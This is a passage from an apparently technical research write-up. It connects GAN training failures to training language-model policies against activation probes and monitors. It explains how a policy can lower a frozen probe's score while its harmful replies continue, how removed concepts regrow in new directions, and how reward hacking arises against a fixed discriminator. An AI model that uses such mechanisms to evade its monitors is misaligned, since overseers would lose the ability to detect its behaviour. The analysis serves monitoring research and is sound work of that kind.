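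A linear score $w^\top x$ with the Wasserstein objective is a starker example. The difference between the average scores of real and generated samples is then $w^\top$ times the difference between their means. If the generator always outputs the mean of the data, this difference is zero for every $w$, so the discriminator cannot detect the collapse.

More real data do not help, because the limit is the discriminator's capacity. Arora and colleagues also proved that a mixture of a limited number of generators, paired with a discriminator that always outputs ½, is an approximate equilibrium. The proof assumes that a generator can come close to producing any single point and that the discriminator's output does not change too sharply with its input. A discriminator that can only guess therefore does not prove that the samples are as varied as the data.

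However, the result shows only that a large number of distinct samples is enough to pass. Ignoring the constant and the logarithm, $m$ is about 100 million for a discriminator with a million parameters and $\epsilon = 0.1$, which is more than the number of images in most datasets. A discriminator that size could easily detect that nine of the ten digits are missing. The capacity result therefore explains a subtle shortage of variety but not severe mode collapse, which is explained by the arguments about fixed discriminators and cycling.

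A discriminator with unlimited capacity has the opposite problem. Suppose the generator is perfect, so that real and generated samples come from the same distribution, a Gaussian in $d$ dimensions scaled so that a typical sample has length 1. Draw $m$ samples of each. With probability 1 no two coincide, so some function outputs 1 on every real sample and 0 on every generated one. The JSD between the two finite sets is $\log 2$, although the JSD between the distributions is zero. This discriminator has memorised the training points without learning what makes a sample real.

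The Wasserstein distance has the same problem. In high dimensions, two independent samples are typically about $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ apart, so turning one set of samples into the other means moving the points a long way. Arora and colleagues showed that the distance between the two sets is at least 1.1 with high probability, even though the true distance is again zero. The result requires the sample size $m$ to be small compared with a quantity that grows exponentially in the dimension $d$, so it holds even for very large datasets when $d$ is in the thousands.

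Such a discriminator also rewards copying the training set. A generator that does this gets a JSD of nearly zero, while one that produces new samples from the true distribution gets the worst possible JSD.

The condition on $m$ also describes when overfitting cannot happen. If the real and generated samples each number at least $m$, the distance that a $p$-parameter discriminator measures on them is within $\epsilon$ of the true distance. For the 60,000 images of a common benchmark and $\epsilon = 0.1$, again ignoring the constant and the logarithm, this guarantee covers discriminators with up to about 600 parameters. Practical discriminators are far larger, so the guarantee does not cover them, though they may still not overfit because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. A discriminator small enough for the guarantee would hardly distinguish the data from the output of a generator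 that had memorised 60,000 images.

Overfitting can also make gradients vanish again. A discriminator that separates the finite samples perfectly can be flat around each of them, even when the underlying distributions overlap completely. Adding noise to the samples helps only if the noise is large enough. In the Gaussian example, Arora and colleagues proved that with $m$ samples, noise below a threshold proportional to $1/\sqrt{\log m}$ leaves the JSD above $\log 2 - 1/m$ with high probability. For 50,000 samples, this bound is within 0.00002 of the maximum.

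## Experiments on GANs for images and text

### Mode collapse and unrolling

The two-mode and circle examples predict that a collapsed generator will move from one mode to another without settling. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* reports the same behaviour in neural networks trained with ordinary gradient steps. The real data were eight clusters of points arranged in a circle. A standard GAN put most of its samples on one cluster at a time, moved around the circle as the discriminator learned to reject samples from each cluster, and never converged.

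Unrolling lets the generator anticipate the discriminator's response. Let $\theta$ be the generator's weights, $\psi$ the discriminator's weights and $f$ the GAN objective. Before each generator update, the training program simulates $K$ discriminator updates, which give weights $\psi_K$. The generator then descends the gradient

$$\frac{d}{d\theta} f(\theta, \psi_K(\theta)) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \psi_K}\,\frac{d\psi_K}{d\theta}$$

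The first term treats the discriminator as fixed, as ordinary GAN training does, and the second accounts for how the discriminator would change. If the generator concentrates its samples on one point, the discriminator will learn to give that point a low score, and the second term penalises the generator for this in advance. Simply training the discriminator for $K$ extra steps would leave this term out. With $K = 10$, the generator soon covered all eight clusters.

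A harder test used images that stack three random handwritten digits, one in each colour channel, which makes 1,000 equally common combinations. The experimenters drew 25,600 samples from each trained generator and used a digit classifier to count the combinations that appeared at least once.

| Simulated discriminator steps | Combinations found, discriminator ¼ the generator's size | Combinations found, discriminator ½ the generator's size |
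|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 628 |
| 1 | 65 | 524 |
| 5 | 236 | 732 |
| 10 | 327 | 817 |

Unrolling helped most when the discriminator was small. Network size mattered at least as much as unrolling, since networks of a more typical size produced all 1,000 combinations without it. This is a bad sign for activation monitors, because a probe is far smaller relative to its policy than any of these discriminators were relative to their generators.

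Collapse can also be hard to see. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, samples from standard and unrolled GANs looked equally good. To measure variety, the experimenters searched for the noise vector that made each generator most closely reproduce each of 1,280 training images. They compared four settings, from no unrolling (the standard GAN) to ten steps. The standard GAN gave the best match for 0.63% of the images, and ten-step unrolling for 61%. The computation for each training step grows in proportion to the number of unrolling steps, $K$, which limits the method's use on large networks.

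### Instability at scale

Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, trained BigGANs, then the largest GANs, on the ImageNet photo collection. They measured quality with the Inception Score, which is higher when an image classifier labels the samples confidently and finds many classes among them. Using eight times as many images per training step raised the best previous score by 46%, and making the layers 50% wider added another 21%. But the larger models collapsed during training, with sample quality falling from its best to its worst within a few hundred steps. The final BigGAN design lasted about 165,000 steps on average before this happened, whereas the baseline design ran for a million. The paper reports results from copies of the model saved just before the collapse.

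Brock and colleagues then tried to prevent the collapse. Limiting the growth of the generator's weights didn't work. The gradient penalty that Mescheder and colleagues had proved to stabilise training near equilibrium did work, but at the recommended strength it reduced the Inception Score by 45%. The weakest penalty that still prevented sudden collapse reduced it by 20%. Brock and colleagues preferred to let the model collapse and use a copy saved beforehand.

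Brock and colleagues also restarted training from 10,000 or 20,000 steps before a collapse, with one setting changed. Slowing the discriminator's learning caused immediate collapse. Slowing the generator's learning delayed collapse, sometimes by more than 100,000 steps, but the samples stopped improving. They suggested that training collapses when the discriminator can't keep up and stay close to its optimum. This agrees with the mathematical argument that a generator collapses when it trains against a discriminator that does not respond.

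### Discriminator overfitting

Brock and colleagues also tested whether their discriminators had memorised the training images. The discriminators classified over 98% of training images correctly but only 50–55% of other real images from the same collection, which is about as good as guessing. The generators did not copy the training set, though, since even the training images most similar to a generated one were visibly different from it. Arora and colleagues' example of a discriminator that rewards copying shows a possible result of memorisation that did not occur here. Brock and colleagues thought memorisation was compatible with the discriminator's role, which is to pass on what the training data contain.

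BigGAN models remained stable for hundreds of thousands of training steps on a collection of 292 million images, more than a hundred times larger than ImageNet. This suggests that too little data contributes to collapse, but the larger collection also differed from ImageNet in content, which may explain some of the stability.

In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020) trained StyleGAN2, a leading image GAN, on random subsets of different sizes from a collection of 70,000 face photographs. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features an image classifier computes from generated and real images. A lower FID is better. Every run began the same way, but the FID eventually started to rise, and it rose earlier with less data. At about the same time, the discriminator's scores for training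 images and generated images stopped overlapping. Its scores for real images outside the training set drifted towards those for generated images, as one would expect from memorisation.

The overfitted discriminator also gave worse gradients. Karras and colleagues observed that it came to rely on only a few features, so the generator could produce images that were otherwise nonsensical. A linear probe is similarly limited from the start, because it reads a single direction in activation space.

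Using a smaller discriminator did not help. It generally made the images worse and did not prevent overfitting.

Adaptive discriminator augmentation randomly distorts both real and generated images before the discriminator sees them, using flips, rotations, shifts and colour changes. The discriminator rarely sees the same picture twice, so it has more trouble memorising them. The generator may learn to produce distorted images unless the distortions leave enough information to recover the original distribution. Blacking out a random 90% of images is harmless, because the remaining 10% still show what the originals look like. Turning every image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees with equal probability is harmful, because upright and sideways faces become equally common. If the program skips the rotation often enough, upright faces are again the most common and the generator learns the right orientation.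 In the experiments, distortions were unlikely to appear in the generated images when the program applied each one with a probability below about 0.8.

The right probability of distortion depends on the dataset and changes during training, so the program adjusts it. It counts each training image as +1 if the discriminator's raw score for it is positive and −1 if the score is negative, then averages these values. An average of 0 suggests no overfitting, and an average of 1 means the discriminator recognises every training image. The program increases the probability when the average exceeds 0.6, which corresponds to 80% of training images having positive scores, and reduces it when the average is lower.

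| Dataset | Training images | FID without augmentation | FID with adaptive augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces from artworks | 1,336 | 57.3 | 18.2 |
| Breast cancer tissue | 1,944 | 97.7 | 15.7 |
| Dogs | about 5,000 | 19.4 | 7.4 |
| Wild animals | about 5,000 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-10, with class labels | 50,000 | 7.0 | 3.5 |

FID is biased on small datasets, but an unbiased measure showed the same pattern on the first four datasets. With 140,000 images (the 70,000 faces and their mirror images), every kind of distortion made the results worse. The remedy is therefore specific to overfitting. Arjovsky and Bottou had recommended adding noise to restore the generator's gradient, but noise was not particularly useful as a distortion in tests with 2,000 images. Most of the benefit in those tests came from geometric changes such as flips, rotations and shifts.

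### GAN training since R3GAN

By 2025, GANs had a reputation for being hard to train, and much of image generation had moved to diffusion models, which turn noise into an image over many steps. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* that this reputation was out of date. They built R3GAN, a simplified GAN based on a loss that combines two earlier ideas.

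The first idea, from Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, is to score real and generated samples in pairs. In the convention where a high score means real, the discriminator minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(D(x_{\text{real}}) - D(x_{\text{generated}})\big)$$

and the generator tries to increase the same quantity. An ordinary discriminator can separate all real samples from all generated ones with a single boundary. The generator can then satisfy it by moving every sample just across that boundary, wherever crossing is easiest, which is one way that modes get lost. With the paired loss, a generated sample competes with each real sample, so the generator has a reason to approach all of them.

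The second idea is the gradient penalty. Mescheder and colleagues proved convergence with the penalty on only real or only generated samples, and Huang and colleagues extended this proof to the paired loss. They then tested both losses on the stacked digits, which have 1,000 combinations. When they penalized only real samples, training diverged early under both the ordinary and the paired loss, at every strength they tried from 0.1 to 100. Training was stable under either loss when they penalized both kinds of sample, with the ordinary loss finding 693 combinations and the paired loss finding all 1,000.

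The proof covers only training that starts close to equilibrium, so the divergence does not contradict it. Early in training, real and generated samples are far apart, so a penalty at the real samples has little effect on the discriminator's slope at the generated ones. Huang and colleagues saw that slope explode whenever training diverged. In the stacked-digit experiments, the penalties fixed non-convergence but did not fix mode collapse on their own, which shows that the two failures are distinct.

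The stable loss let Huang and colleagues remove many of StyleGAN2's special techniques and use a more modern network design. On face images, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, it reached 2.09 in a single pass, while EDM, a strong diffusion model, reached 2.23 in 79 passes. Its samples on that dataset were slightly less varied than those of many diffusion models. Huang and colleagues did not test R3GAN on larger ImageNet images or on generating images from text. Other researchers have since used it on small datasets; *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) applied it to images of embryos.

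### Generators trained against frozen classifiers

In all of the experiments above, the discriminator trains alongside the generator. In *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers*, Pathak and Dufour (2023) added a classifier that stays fixed while the generator trains, then tested the generator with classifiers not used in its training. This is the closest GAN counterpart to training a policy against a frozen probe and testing it with a refitted one.

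The study proceeds in rounds. In round 0, Pathak and Dufour trained a pool of ordinary GANs, each from a different random start. They then trained classifiers to tell real images from the generators' output. Even very good generators leave consistent flaws, called artifacts, that a separate classifier can learn. For StyleGAN2 faces, a classifier needed images from several generators before it reliably recognised the output of a new one, so they trained each classifier on images from 15 generators.

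In round 1, they froze the classifiers and trained a new pool of GANs from scratch. Each new generator had to fool its own discriminator $D$ and a frozen classifier $C$, by minimising

$$-\log D(G(z)) - \varphi \log C(G(z))$$

where $C$ returns its estimate of the probability that an image is real, and $\varphi$ sets the weight of the classifier. The gradient passes through the classifier to the pixels, as it passes through a frozen probe to the activations. Finally, they trained new classifiers on the output of the new generators, and the next round began. In the main experiment, each generator had to fool one classifier from every earlier round.

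With $\varphi = 0.001$, the StyleGAN2 generators learned early in training to fool the frozen classifier, and they also fooled other classifiers of the same design that had not been used in that training. Classifiers built on ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition design, detected only about 3% of the new images. New classifiers of the same design then detected more than 99%.

| Round | Generated images detected by the previous round's classifiers | Detected by the same round's new classifiers | Detected by the next round's classifiers | FID |
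|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 99.3% | 0.0% | 37.0 |
| 1 | 2.8% | 99.6% | 73.4% | 36.6 |
| 2 | 1.3% | 95.7% | 18.4% | 36.7 |
| 3 | 1.4% | 93.1% | 6.8% | 36.4 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 85.8% | – | 36.8 |

Every classifier was at least 95% accurate on real images it had not seen in training, so the high detection rates did not come from labelling everything as generated. Fooling the classifiers barely changed image quality as measured by FID. The generators replaced one set of artifacts with another, and they shared the new artifacts too, since each new classifier had trained on only some of the round's generators but could recognise images from others that had started from different random weights. The detection rate fell in later rounds, however, and Pathak and Dufour suggested that the generators might eventually stop sharing artifacts.

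Round 1 classifiers detected essentially none of the round 0 images, which the round 0 classifiers had detected easily. A classifier trained only on the latest generators does not learn artifacts that those generators no longer produce. In a variant of the experiment, generators were trained to fool only the previous round's classifier. They succeeded, but the classifier from two rounds earlier easily detected their images. The generators were alternating between two sets of artifacts, much like the generator that alternates between modes A and B in the two-mode example.

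The generated images fooled classifiers not used in training to varying degrees, depending on classifier design. The next table shows how often these classifiers detected the images.

| Classifier doing the detecting | Generator trained to fool ResNet-50 | Generator trained to fool Inception-v3 | Generator trained to fool MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 74% | 50% |
| Inception-v3 | 51% | 16% | 53% |
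| MobileNetV2 | 31% | 36% | 41% |

A classifier of a different design thus caught between about a third and three quarters of the images without any retraining. The MobileNetV2 classifiers, which have about a tenth as many parameters as the other two designs, varied more. Six of the ten formed a group in which fooling one meant fooling the rest. These six still caught at least 98% of the images from generators trained against either of two classifiers outside the group. Pathak and Dufour suggest that a small classifier learns only some of the available artifacts. When the generator had to fool many such classifiers at once, around ten by their estimate, it began to fool unseen ones too. If probes behave similarly, training against many of them would remove more of the unwanted signal but leave fewer similar probes that still work afterwards.

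A smaller experiment gave a different result. DCGAN, an early and simple image GAN, learned to fool the classifier in its loss when $\varphi$ was large, but other classifiers trained in the same way still detected its handwritten digits. As $\varphi$ increased further, the digits became unrecognisable. The two experiments differ in generator, classifier and dataset, so they do not show which of these caused the different results.

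The comparison with activation monitors has limits. A generated image remains generated however many classifiers it fools, so a new classifier may succeed by finding an unrelated flaw, whereas a refitted probe has to find the same concept, such as harmfulness, along a new direction. Pathak and Dufour also trained each generator from scratch, while a policy starts as a capable model and may have less freedom to change. If the results carry over despite these differences, training against a frozen monitor will defeat similar monitors, and fitting a new monitor will restore most of the lost detection, but a monitor fitted only to the latest model may miss what an older one caught.

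### Text GANs and likelihood training

SeqGAN (2017) and several later text GANs used the discriminator's score as a reward for reinforcement learning, because a gradient cannot pass through the choice of a token. The generator learned which texts scored well, but not in which direction to change each token.

The usual alternative to a text GAN is likelihood training, in which the model learns to assign a high probability to each next token in real text. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia et al., 2018) compared the two and found that likelihood training was better. Earlier comparisons had focused mostly on the quality of individual samples. Text GANs did well by that standard partly because they produced less varied text, which is a mild form of mode collapse.

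A likelihood-trained model can make the same trade of variety for quality without adversarial training, by lowering its sampling temperature $T$. Sampling raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales, so a lower temperature favours likely tokens more strongly. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at $T = 1$ have probabilities of about 0.94 and 0.06 at $T = 0.5$. Caccia and colleagues varied the temperature and compared GANs with likelihood-trained models at matching levels of quality or variety. The likelihood-trained models did better across the whole range.

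### Co-trained discriminators for large language models

Researchers returned to adversarial training for text once both networks could start from a capable language model. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used it for distillation, in which a smaller student model learns from a larger teacher. The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, which provides text but not token probabilities. The students were open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

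The discriminator is a copy of the student with an added output that gives a whole response a single score. It scores a teacher response and a student response to the same prompt, and minimises R3GAN's paired loss. The student trains with GRPO, using the discriminator's score as the reward. During an initial warm-up, the student trains on the teacher's responses by ordinary likelihood training, while the discriminator learns to tell the two models' responses apart. The two networks then train against each other for two passes through about 200,000 prompts.

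Ye and colleagues compared this co-trained discriminator with a fixed one. To make the fixed one, they froze the student after its warm-up, trained a discriminator on its responses for two passes, and then froze the discriminator. When they trained the student with this discriminator as the reward, it was reward hacking after about 300 steps. Its responses grew to as many as 1,300 tokens, while the teacher's averaged about 330 on the main test set. With the co-trained discriminator, they saw no reward hacking during a run of about 2,400 steps in total.

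When a separate discriminator reads only text, the student can raise its score only by changing what it writes. The hacking was therefore visible in the responses, which it would not be if a policy changed only its activations. The fixed discriminator had been trained on the kind of responses the student soon stopped writing, so it was extrapolating when it scored very long ones. A co-trained discriminator is also trained on the long responses, so it learns that they come from the student and lowers their scores.

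The co-trained version still drifted somewhat. The largest student's responses on the main test set lengthened from 322 to 439 tokens. Ye and colleagues chose which saved copy of each model to report partly by whether its responses had an acceptable length, so the reported models may understate the problem.

Adversarial training produced better students than likelihood training on the same teacher responses. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, graded each student response against a reference answer on a scale where 50 means equal quality. The largest student scored 52.1 after adversarial training and 50.6 after likelihood training, and the teacher scored 51.7. Human judges also preferred the adversarially trained students in most comparisons. But these tests did not measure variety, so they can't show whether the objection that Caccia and colleagues raised against earlier text GANs applies here.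 In a small simulation by Ye and colleagues, the adversarially trained student concentrated on the parts of the teacher's distribution that it could reproduce, while the likelihood-trained student covered all of them. They regard this concentration as an advantage for distillation, but the same tendency produces mode collapse.

Other tests showed that the two networks need to be evenly matched. Skipping the student's warm-up lowered the 7-billion-parameter student's score from 50.8 to 49.7, which Ye and colleagues attribute to a discriminator that could tell the models apart too easily. Skipping the discriminator's warm-up instead lowered the score to 49.0, slightly below likelihood training alone. Making the discriminator two or more times as large also lowered scores slightly. The smallest student scored 48.9 with the paired loss and 47.9 with the standard GAN classification loss.

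Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, repeated the method with two students and three judge models. It again beat likelihood training, by average margins of 0.1 to 2.4 points. They also examined what happens to the discriminator as the student changes. They showed that the best possible score for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

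$$r(x, y) = \log \frac{\tau(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $\tau$ is the teacher's distribution, $q$ is the distribution of the student responses used to train the discriminator, and $c(x)$ is the same for every response to the prompt. If $q$ contains only the student's latest responses, the ideal reward changes after every update. The discriminator may also forget a fault that the student has temporarily stopped making, just as the round 1 classifiers in Pathak and Dufour's study missed round 0 images.

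Ma and colleagues therefore kept a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons, which covers about 16 training steps, and drew half of each discriminator batch from it. The student still trained only on new responses. Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, and the student currently does the reverse. The ideal reward for A then exceeds that for B by $\log 16 \approx 2.77$. If the student's earlier responses were split evenly, mixing them in reduces the gap to about 2.01. GRPO would cancel this change because it rescales the rewards for each prompt. With more than two kinds of answer, however, the relative gaps also change, and rescaling does not cancel that.

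The pool raised average scores by 1 to 2 points for both students under all three judges. In one pair of runs with 748 discriminator updates each, the discriminator's accuracy on new responses fell below 50% six times without the pool and once with it. The student was briefly ahead during these dips, which are a small sign of the non-convergence found in GANs. The counts are weak evidence because they come from a single pair of runs, and they reflect changes in the student as well as the discriminator.

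Without the pool, the discriminator's accuracy averaged 89%, far above the 50% of a GAN at equilibrium, but the student still improved. In an image GAN with the original saturating loss, a discriminator this accurate might leave the generator with little gradient. GRPO rescales the rewards, so even small differences between scores can produce a full-sized update. Vanishing gradients should therefore be less of a problem when a score is used as a reward, as long as the score still ranks the responses usefully.

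## Mathematical results on training against a monitor

Li and Dou note in *Making Method of Moments Great Again?* (2020) that GAN training usually stops once the discriminator can no longer tell generated samples from real data. That counts as success, because the generator's only purpose is to produce convincing samples. When a policy trains against a monitor, the same outcome may mean either that the policy behaves better or that it has learned to evade the monitor. The monitor's scores look the same in both cases, so researchers need a separate measure of behaviour to tell them apart.

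The blog post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates why a test loses value once it becomes a target. A stranger who can translate a phrase into French probably speaks French. But if a poster offers a million pounds to the first person who can say a certain sentence in French on the next street corner, passers-by who speak no French will look it up, so a correct answer is no longer evidence that someone speaks the language. The post also considers the objection that the test may be weak to begin with. If 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are twice as likely to pass, about 2% of those that pass are aligned. Training every model until it passes brings this back to 1%, unless the training also makes some of them aligned. By the same reasoning, a low score from a probe not used in training is better evidence than one from the probe that was.

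### Other differences from a GAN

In a GAN, only the discriminator's output shapes the generator. A policy usually also has a task reward, which may favour the behaviour that the monitor penalises. Fel and colleagues point out that a policy that reads the unit tests may earn the same benchmark reward as one that solves the problem. If cheating is easier, the policy may lose less reward by hiding the signs of cheating than by giving it up.

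The KL penalty does not prevent training from lowering the probe's score while leaving the harmful replies unchanged, because it does not constrain the activations. Suppose a layer computes two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, the rest of the network uses only $h_1$, and the probe's score is $h_1 + h_2$. On harmful replies, $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 0$. If training changes $h_2$ to $-1$, the score falls from 1 to 0, while the output probabilities, the KL penalty and the harmful replies all stay the same. A GAN's generator, by contrast, can affect the discriminator's score only by changing the image.

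A probe also has little capacity. *Approximation and Convergence Properties of Generative Adversarial Learning* (2017) examines discriminators from a limited class of functions. Under some conditions, the generator reaches its optimum when

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[f(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_g}[f(x)] \quad \text{for every } f \text{ in the class}$$

For linear functions, this requires only equal means, as in the earlier example of a generator that always outputs the mean of the data. Li and Dou observed that early in GAN training the discriminator pushes the generator to match low-degree moments, such as means and covariances. They also proved that matching these moments is enough to learn some distributions, including ones that two-layer networks generate. Such matching is a problem for a monitor, because if activations with and without harmful content have the same mean,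 no linear probe can do better than a constant guess, however much the two sets differ in other ways.

### Vanishing gradients and the saturation example

If vanishing gradients carry over, the monitor's penalty will stop changing the policy while the unwanted behaviour continues. Whether this happens depends on how the loss uses the probe's score. Let $z$ be the raw score and $p = \sigma(z)$ the probability that the probe assigns to harmful content. If the penalty is $p$ itself, as in Wehner and Fritz's toxicity experiment, its slope is

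$$\frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p)$$

which vanishes as $p$ approaches either 0 or 1. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* instead uses the hinge $\max(0, 1+z)$, whose slope is 1 until the score reaches the margin of $-1$ and 0 beyond it.

| Raw score $z$ | Probability $p$ | Slope of the penalty $p$ | Slope of the hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 1 |
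| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 0.378 | 0.235 | 1 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0 |
| −6 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0 |

With the probability penalty, a token at $z = 6$ gets about a hundredth of the gradient of a token at $z = 0$, so training does the least to reduce the content that the probe scores as most harmful. The saturating GAN loss has the same problem, and the hinge corrects it.

The gradient of a linear probe's raw score with respect to the activation is the weight vector $w$ everywhere, so the probe cannot be flat around its inputs, whereas a GAN's discriminator can. Saturation at the upper end therefore comes only from the function applied to the probe's score, and designers can choose a different function.

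The gradient vanishes at the lower end under both penalties. It should vanish if the policy has stopped misbehaving, but it also vanishes if the policy has only moved its activations past the margin. This happened in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, where the frozen-probe loss reached zero while harmful compliance persisted. In that case the gradient vanishes because the probe has stopped working, rather than because the discriminator is too good, as in a GAN.

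When the score serves as a reward, the gradient depends on how much the reward varies between replies. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that for a single prompt

$$\|\nabla_\theta V\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma \cdot \text{STD}^{2/3}$$

Here $V$ is the expected reward, $L$ the length of the reply in tokens, $\gamma$ a bound on how much the model's logits change with its weights, and STD the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's replies. The rewards lie between $-1$ and 1. If nearly every reply gets the same bad score, the gradient is close to zero even though the policy is far from optimal.

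For example, suppose a policy chooses between a harmful reply with reward 0 and a harmless one with reward 1, and picks the harmless one with probability $q = \sigma(a)$. The expected reward is $q$, and its derivative with respect to the logit $a$ is $q(1-q)$, the same formula as for the saturated probe. At $q = 0.001$, the derivative is about 0.001. In a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, Razin and colleagues found that three had a considerable number of prompts where the reward was low on average and almost never varied. A short phase of supervised training helped, and on some datasets 1% of the examples was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it achieved after supervised training on all of them.

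The theorem covers the plain policy gradient, and a similar result has been proved for PPO, another common algorithm. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which makes the bound proportional to $\text{STD}^{-1/3}$, so it no longer forces the gradient towards zero. But GRPO still learns nothing from a group in which every reply has the same reward. With $q = 0.001$, a group of eight replies contains a harmless one only 0.8% of the time.

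### Signs of the other three failures

Mode collapse would appear as replies that grow more and more alike, such as one refusal sentence for every prompt or a stock phrase that the probe happens to score well. The GAN argument applies most directly to a frozen probe used as a reward, because the best policy then always produces the highest-scoring reply. A KL penalty weakens this prediction. The policy that maximises the reward $r$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence is

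$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the reference model. Take the earlier digit example, with scores of 0.52 for sixes and 0.50 for the rest. If a policy starts by choosing all ten digits equally often and gets these scores as rewards, sixes make up about 12% of its output at $\beta = 0.1$, 45% at $\beta = 0.01$ and practically all of it at $\beta = 0.001$. Some loss of variety is also the purpose of the training, since a policy that no longer writes harmful replies has dropped a mode on purpose. The loss is a warning sign when it affects replies to harmless prompts, or when the remaining replies are useless.

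Non-convergence can occur only if the monitor changes in response to the model, so it can't occur with a frozen probe. With a refitted probe, the expected sign of non-convergence is a cycle in which each refit restores detection and the next stretch of training lowers it again, while the probe's direction keeps changing. Older probes might also start to work again, as the classifiers from two rounds earlier did in Pathak and Dufour's experiment.

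A change in a concept's direction is, by itself, weak evidence of non-convergence. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) fitted probes for harmful requests to base models from four families and applied them to two successors, a distilled reasoning model and an instruction-tuned chat model. The direction had rotated by up to 35°, but the old probes had a similar AUROC on the successors. This is plausible because, if a concept's direction turns by 35° and nothing else changes, the old probe still measures $\cos 35° \approx 82\%$ of the separation between the classes. Showing non-convergence would therefore require seeing detection repeatedly fail and recover.

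Discriminator overfitting would appear as a gap between a probe's AUROC on the examples used to fit it and its AUROC on new outputs of the current policy. Even a linear probe can memorise its training examples, because activations have so many entries. With $d$ weights and a constant, it can separate any labelling of $d+1$ points unless they all lie in one hyperplane. Wehner and Fritz fitted each probe to 500 averaged activations with more than a thousand entries each, so some linear probe could have separated even random labels perfectly. A linear probe can therefore have both problems that Arora and colleagues found, missing real differences because it is linear and fitting accidental ones because its inputs have so many dimensions. Held-out examples reveal the accidental fit only if they resemble the current policy's outputs. A refit that recomputes activations on the same old completions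 may miss a new style of harmful reply.

### Why a removed concept grows back

GAN theory treats the generator as a source of samples and has little to say about how a concept moves inside it. Fel and colleagues studied this movement in a linear model small enough to solve. The input $x$ has some core features and one unwanted feature $x_u$, which also helps to predict the target $y$. An encoder $W$ turns the input into a hidden vector, and a head $v$ turns the hidden vector into a prediction. The model trains until it uses $x_u$. Then a projection $P = I - aa^\top$ removes the direction $a$ in which the encoder wrote $x_u$, and training continues:

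$$\hat{y} = v^\top P\,W x$$

The projection represents an infinitely strong penalty on activations along $a$. Because nothing along $a$ reaches the head, the model can use $x_u$ again only by encoding it somewhere else.

Let $\delta = \hat{y} - y$ be the prediction error under a squared loss, and let $W_u$ be the column of $W$ that reads $x_u$. By the chain rule, gradient descent with very small steps changes this column at the rate

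$$\dot{W}_u = -(Pv)\,\mathbb{E}[\delta\, x_u]$$

The vector $Pv$ has no component along $a$, so the old encoding does not change and the new one grows in the remaining directions. The right-hand side does not contain $W_u$, so the new encoding can grow even if no trace of the concept remains. Just after the projection, the prediction lacks the contribution of $x_u$. If that contribution had weight $\beta_u$, and $x_u$ has variance 1 and is independent of the core features, then $\mathbb{E}[\delta\, x_u] = -\beta_u$ and the new encoding grows at the rate $\beta_u\,Pv$ from the first step.

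In a small example, the target is $y = x_c + x_u$, where $x_c$ is a core feature and $x_u$ is the unwanted one. The hidden vector has $x_c$ as its first entry and $x_u$ as its second, and the head adds the two. Removing the second entry leaves the prediction $\hat{y} = x_c$. With a step size of 0.1, the first update adds $0.1\,x_u$ to the first entry, and after ten updates the weight of $x_u$ in the prediction is back to 0.73. The encoder still writes $x_u$ into the second entry, where it has no effect. The original probe reads that removed entry, so it detects nothing in what the head receives. A refitted linear probe reads the first entry and detects $x_u$ again. In Fel and colleagues' own run of the linear model, the correlation between the rebuilt direction and the unwanted feature rose from 0.02 to 0.61.

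The rate is proportional to $\beta_u$, so the rebuild happens only to the extent that the task rewards the concept. A policy whose task reward favours cheating has an incentive to rebuild that concept, while one whose task reward does not depend on harmfulness should have much less incentive to rebuild harmfulness. The mathematical model has no KL penalty and no monitor score to differentiate, so it describes only the pressure from the task, not the direct pressure that a score term would put on activations.

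If core features can substitute for the concept, the model can recover some of the lost accuracy without it. Fel and colleagues solved a simplified case in which $x_u$ has correlation $\rho$ with a combination of core features. The model first recovers quickly, relying partly on the substitute, then slowly shifts back to $x_u$. The fast phase is $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$ times as fast as the slow one. For $\rho = 0.9$, the weight on the substitute peaks when only 4% of the extra loss remains and the weight on $x_u$ is 55% of its original value. With no correlation, the weight on $x_u$ would be back to 81% of its original value at the same loss. A short run can therefore leave the model less dependent on the concept than a longer run would.

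The new encoding lies along $Pv$, the direction the head uses to read the core features, so removing the rebuilt concept also damages those features. Fel and colleagues also extended the result to residual networks, in which each block adds its output to a shared running vector, as in most language models. Every block before the projection receives a gradient that favours rebuilding the concept. Only the output weights of the last block before the projection have a frozen part, so earlier blocks can also change how they write the concept.

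### What the refit period changes

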